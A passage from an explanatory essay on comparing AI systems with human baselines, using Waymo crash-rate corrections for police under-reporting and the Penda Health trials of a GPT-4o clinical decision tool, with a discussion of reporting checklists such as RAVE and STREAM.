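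| Share of human injury crashes that police record | Waymo's record is complete | Waymo's record has half | Waymo's record has a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% lower | 48% lower | 5% higher |
| 68% (the usual estimate) | 82% lower | 64% lower | 29% lower |
| 50% | 87% lower | 74% lower | 48% lower |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers would disappear only if its record were missing about three-quarters of its injury crashes while police recorded all of human drivers' injury crashes, which is very unlikely.

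The table does not vary the area used for the human baseline, though in San Francisco that choice matters much more than the correction does.

For minor crashes, a plausible correction can change whether human drivers or self-driving cars appear safer. In a 2016 study commissioned by Google, *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues examined the company's self-driving cars, which were the forerunners of Waymo's and still had a person behind the wheel. The cars had 3.2 crashes per million miles, according to NDTV's *Google commissioned study finds self driving cars involved in fewer crashes*. American police files show about 1.9 for human drivers, which would make the cars' crash rate 68 per cent higher.

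The cars look better than human drivers only if police record fewer than 59 per cent of crashes, and the federal estimates fall on both sides of that figure. NHTSA's telephone survey implies that people report at least 64 per cent of crashes to the police. If police recorded every reported crash, the human rate would be at most 3.0 and the cars would still look worse. Blincoe and colleagues' estimates imply that police record about 47 per cent of crashes, which raises the human rate to 4.0 and makes the cars look 21 per cent better.

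This calculation wrongly compares a fleet's crashed vehicles with national crashes. Counting crashed vehicles for both raises the uncorrected human rate to 3.3, about the same as the rate for Google's cars, and the cars then have the lower rate under either correction. But even when the units match, the result can depend on the correction, as it does for Waymo's Californian crashes from 2021 to 2023. Waymo looks 5 per cent better than San Francisco County's drivers with Blincoe and colleagues' correction but at least 9 per cent worse with the telephone survey's, so those figures don't show which was safer.

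Scanlon and colleagues recommend showing results with and without a correction, so that readers can see cases like this. They note that Blanco and colleagues tried low, medium and high corrections for unreported damage-only crashes.

### Giving a range

When nobody has a good estimate of the capture rate, an analyst can calculate worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. To do this, the analyst fills every gap in the data first with one extreme answer and then with the other.

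In the federal inspectors' study of patients discharged in 2018, for example, hospitals had captured 94 of the 299 harm events and missed about 130. It was unclear whether they had captured the other 75. Hospitals therefore captured between 31 per cent of the events, if they missed all 75, and 57 per cent, if they captured all 75.

Suppose another hospital's own system records 10 harm events per 1,000 patients. Dividing by those two capture rates gives a real rate of between about 18 and 32. Now suppose the hospital introduces diagnostic software on one ward, and researchers find all the harm there by reviewing every chart.

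| Harm events per 1,000 patients on the software ward | Compared with the rest of the hospital |
|---|---|
| 15 | Less harm, whatever happened in the 75 unclear cases |
| 25 | Undecided |
| 35 | More harm, whatever happened in the 75 unclear cases |

The bounds can be calculated without guessing why the information is missing, but they assume that this hospital captures harm about as well as the hospitals in the study did. They also don't allow for chance variation in the sample.

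Police data alone can give only a lower bound on the human crash rate, because there is no obvious upper limit on the number of unreported crashes. If the data contain few false entries, this lower bound can be enough to show that an automated fleet whose crashes are all recorded is safer than human drivers, but not that it is more dangerous.

Analysts can sometimes use capture-recapture with a second list of events to narrow the range. If they are unsure what counts as a crash, rather than how many crashes are missing, they can do as Jang did and keep only the findings that hold under every reasonable definition.

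### Counting only what is hard to miss

Another remedy is to ignore minor events and count outcomes that people can hardly fail to notice, such as deaths and airbag deployments. This reduces the need for a correction, but it leaves fewer events to count. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show the cost. The intervals here allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles, 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
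|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.6 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 14 |

The estimate of Waymo's serious-injury rate is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes, but even the top of the interval is 85 per cent below the human rate.

A smaller difference would take many more miles to detect. American vehicles are involved in fatal crashes about 1.96 times per 100 million miles. If an automated fleet had half that rate, it would typically need to drive about 800 million miles, three times Waymo's total, before the interval excluded the human rate. Over that distance, people would have about 16 such crashes and the fleet about 8. Injury crashes are more common, at 3.77 per million miles for human drivers, so about 4 million miles would be enough to detect the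 same halving.

Scanlon and colleagues warn that minor and severe crashes can have different causes, so the plentiful minor crashes may not predict the rare severe ones. For example, a fleet that halves the number of scraped doors may not halve the number of deaths. Likewise, a study of airbag crashes can't show how often a robotaxi scrapes parked cars.

Scanlon and colleagues also suggest filtering crashes by how much the impact changed a vehicle's speed. Event data recorders that meet the federal standard must store impacts that change a car's speed by at least 5 mph, and researchers have begun to build human baselines around that threshold. This threshold doesn't depend on whether a driver calls the police, though someone still has to retrieve the recording. A cutoff can remove much of the data, because many robotaxi crashes barely change either vehicle's speed.

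Counting only severe outcomes works less well in medicine, because hospitals record deaths but often don't record that a wrong diagnosis contributed to them.

### Measuring people with and without AI

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by collecting new data. They give similar cases to both groups, apply one definition of an error, and use judges who don't know which group handled each case. Korom and colleagues did this when they tested AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

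In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study involved AI, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

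The results below are for the main study period, after the first month. The error rates are approximate, worked out from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 22–41% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 7–24% |
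| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 7–18% |

Over the whole study, Penda's staff filed five patient safety reports about visits without AI and seven about visits with it, or roughly 2.6 and 3.4 per 10,000 visits. An analyst who treated those reports as a count of errors would have concluded that clinicians hardly ever made mistakes and that AI raised the error rate by 29 per cent. But twelve reports are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, and they cover only harm and near misses. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused the harm.

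The physicians often disagreed about which visits contained an error. Because they didn't know which clinicians had AI, their rating mistakes probably hid part of the difference rather than creating one. Suppose clinicians actually err in 30 per cent of visits without AI and 20 per cent with it. If the physicians flag 70 per cent of the visits with errors and 20 per cent of those without, they will report error rates of 35 and 30 per cent, which is a reduction of 14 per cent when the real one is a third.

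Blinding can't correct for differences in the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write down the answer could look careless to a physician reading the file. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore be due to better record-keeping, especially for medical histories, where it was largest.

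The measured effect also depends on who rates the visits. Physicians' ratings showed 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI, while GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22 per cent fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because a language model had also prompted the clinicians' notes. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians, so independent confirmation was important.

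### Whether patients did better

Penda's staff telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. But more than 61 per cent of patients in each group did not respond. Depending on how the non-responders fared, the share not feeling better could be anywhere from about 2 to 63 per cent in either group, so the calls can't show which group did better.

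A later trial at Penda, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed up nearly every patient. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0 per cent).

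The clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups, with one supplying 23 per cent of the AI group but only 9 per cent of the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore didn't establish a benefit, though its results make a large benefit or a large increase in failures unlikely.

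Missing patients matter much less here. The researchers lost track of 61 people in the AI group and 29 in the other. If treatment failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the unadjusted failure rates would be 3.4 per cent in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. If it failed for all 29 and none of the 61, the rates would be 2.1 and 2.6 per cent.

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. They found fewer errors in that group, but it did not clearly have fewer treatment failures, perhaps because most patients at these clinics recover even after a mistake, or because two weeks was too short to see the harm. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A developer who reports 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors therefore hasn't shown that harm to patients will fall by the same proportion.

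Both studies compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, so neither measured how often the AI would err working alone. Comparing these groups is right for a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool, but not for one that wants to replace a clinician with it.

### What the checklists require

The RAVE checklist, by Scanlon and colleagues, has 15 recommendations for using crash records to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Other guidance covers tests in which people attempt the same tasks as an AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a way to collect human baselines for a wide range of mental abilities.

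| Issue | RAVE, for crash records | Guidance for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Making the two sides match | Use compatible definitions of crashes and exposure | Use the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*) |
| Describing the people | Summarise the human data and the automated fleet's data | Give the number of participants (*STREAM*) |
| Differences that remain | Vary the assumptions, or choose ones that understate the automated system's safety | Report important differences between the human test and the AI's (*STREAM*) |
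| Uncertainty | Give confidence intervals or use another suitable method | Give suitable summary statistics for human performance (*STREAM*) |
| No sound comparison | Consider calling the result inconclusive | Explain why there is no human baseline and offer another point of reference (*STREAM*) |

RAVE also recommends that researchers state a specific question before they start, describe the fleet, and document each step well enough for someone else to repeat it. "Is this system safer than human drivers?" is too broad because it doesn't specify which drivers, places or crashes to compare.

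*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a human baseline drawn from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for a test of general abilities, but a diagnostic program should be compared with clinicians who do the same work. Few adults could diagnose a stroke from a scan, so beating them would be weak evidence that a hospital should use the software.

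A checklist can't supply missing data. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and three colleagues call on companies to publish their mileage and want independent researchers to have access to the data. They also call on researchers to publish human benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering baseline after seeing the results. All five work for Waymo, which already publishes its mileage and so benefits from a standard that its competitors don't meet.

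### What a controlled study misses

A controlled study may change the care it measures. During the first month at Penda, clinicians often left the AI's red warnings unresolved, and diagnostic errors fell by only 6 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Managers then coached the clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how they ranked. The 16 per cent reduction comes from the period that followed. A clinic that switched the tool on without these measures might get a result closer to the first month's.

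The patients and clinics may also be unrepresentative. Agweyu and colleagues excluded people who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, for whom a mistake could be especially dangerous. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool might prevent more errors at a clinic with weaker supervision.

Rare harms are the hardest for such a study to measure. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, too few to show whether AI changed the risk of either outcome. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. At the pace of their trial, enrolling that many would take nearly two and a half years, and the clinics might well have replaced GPT-4o with a newer model before the results arrived.
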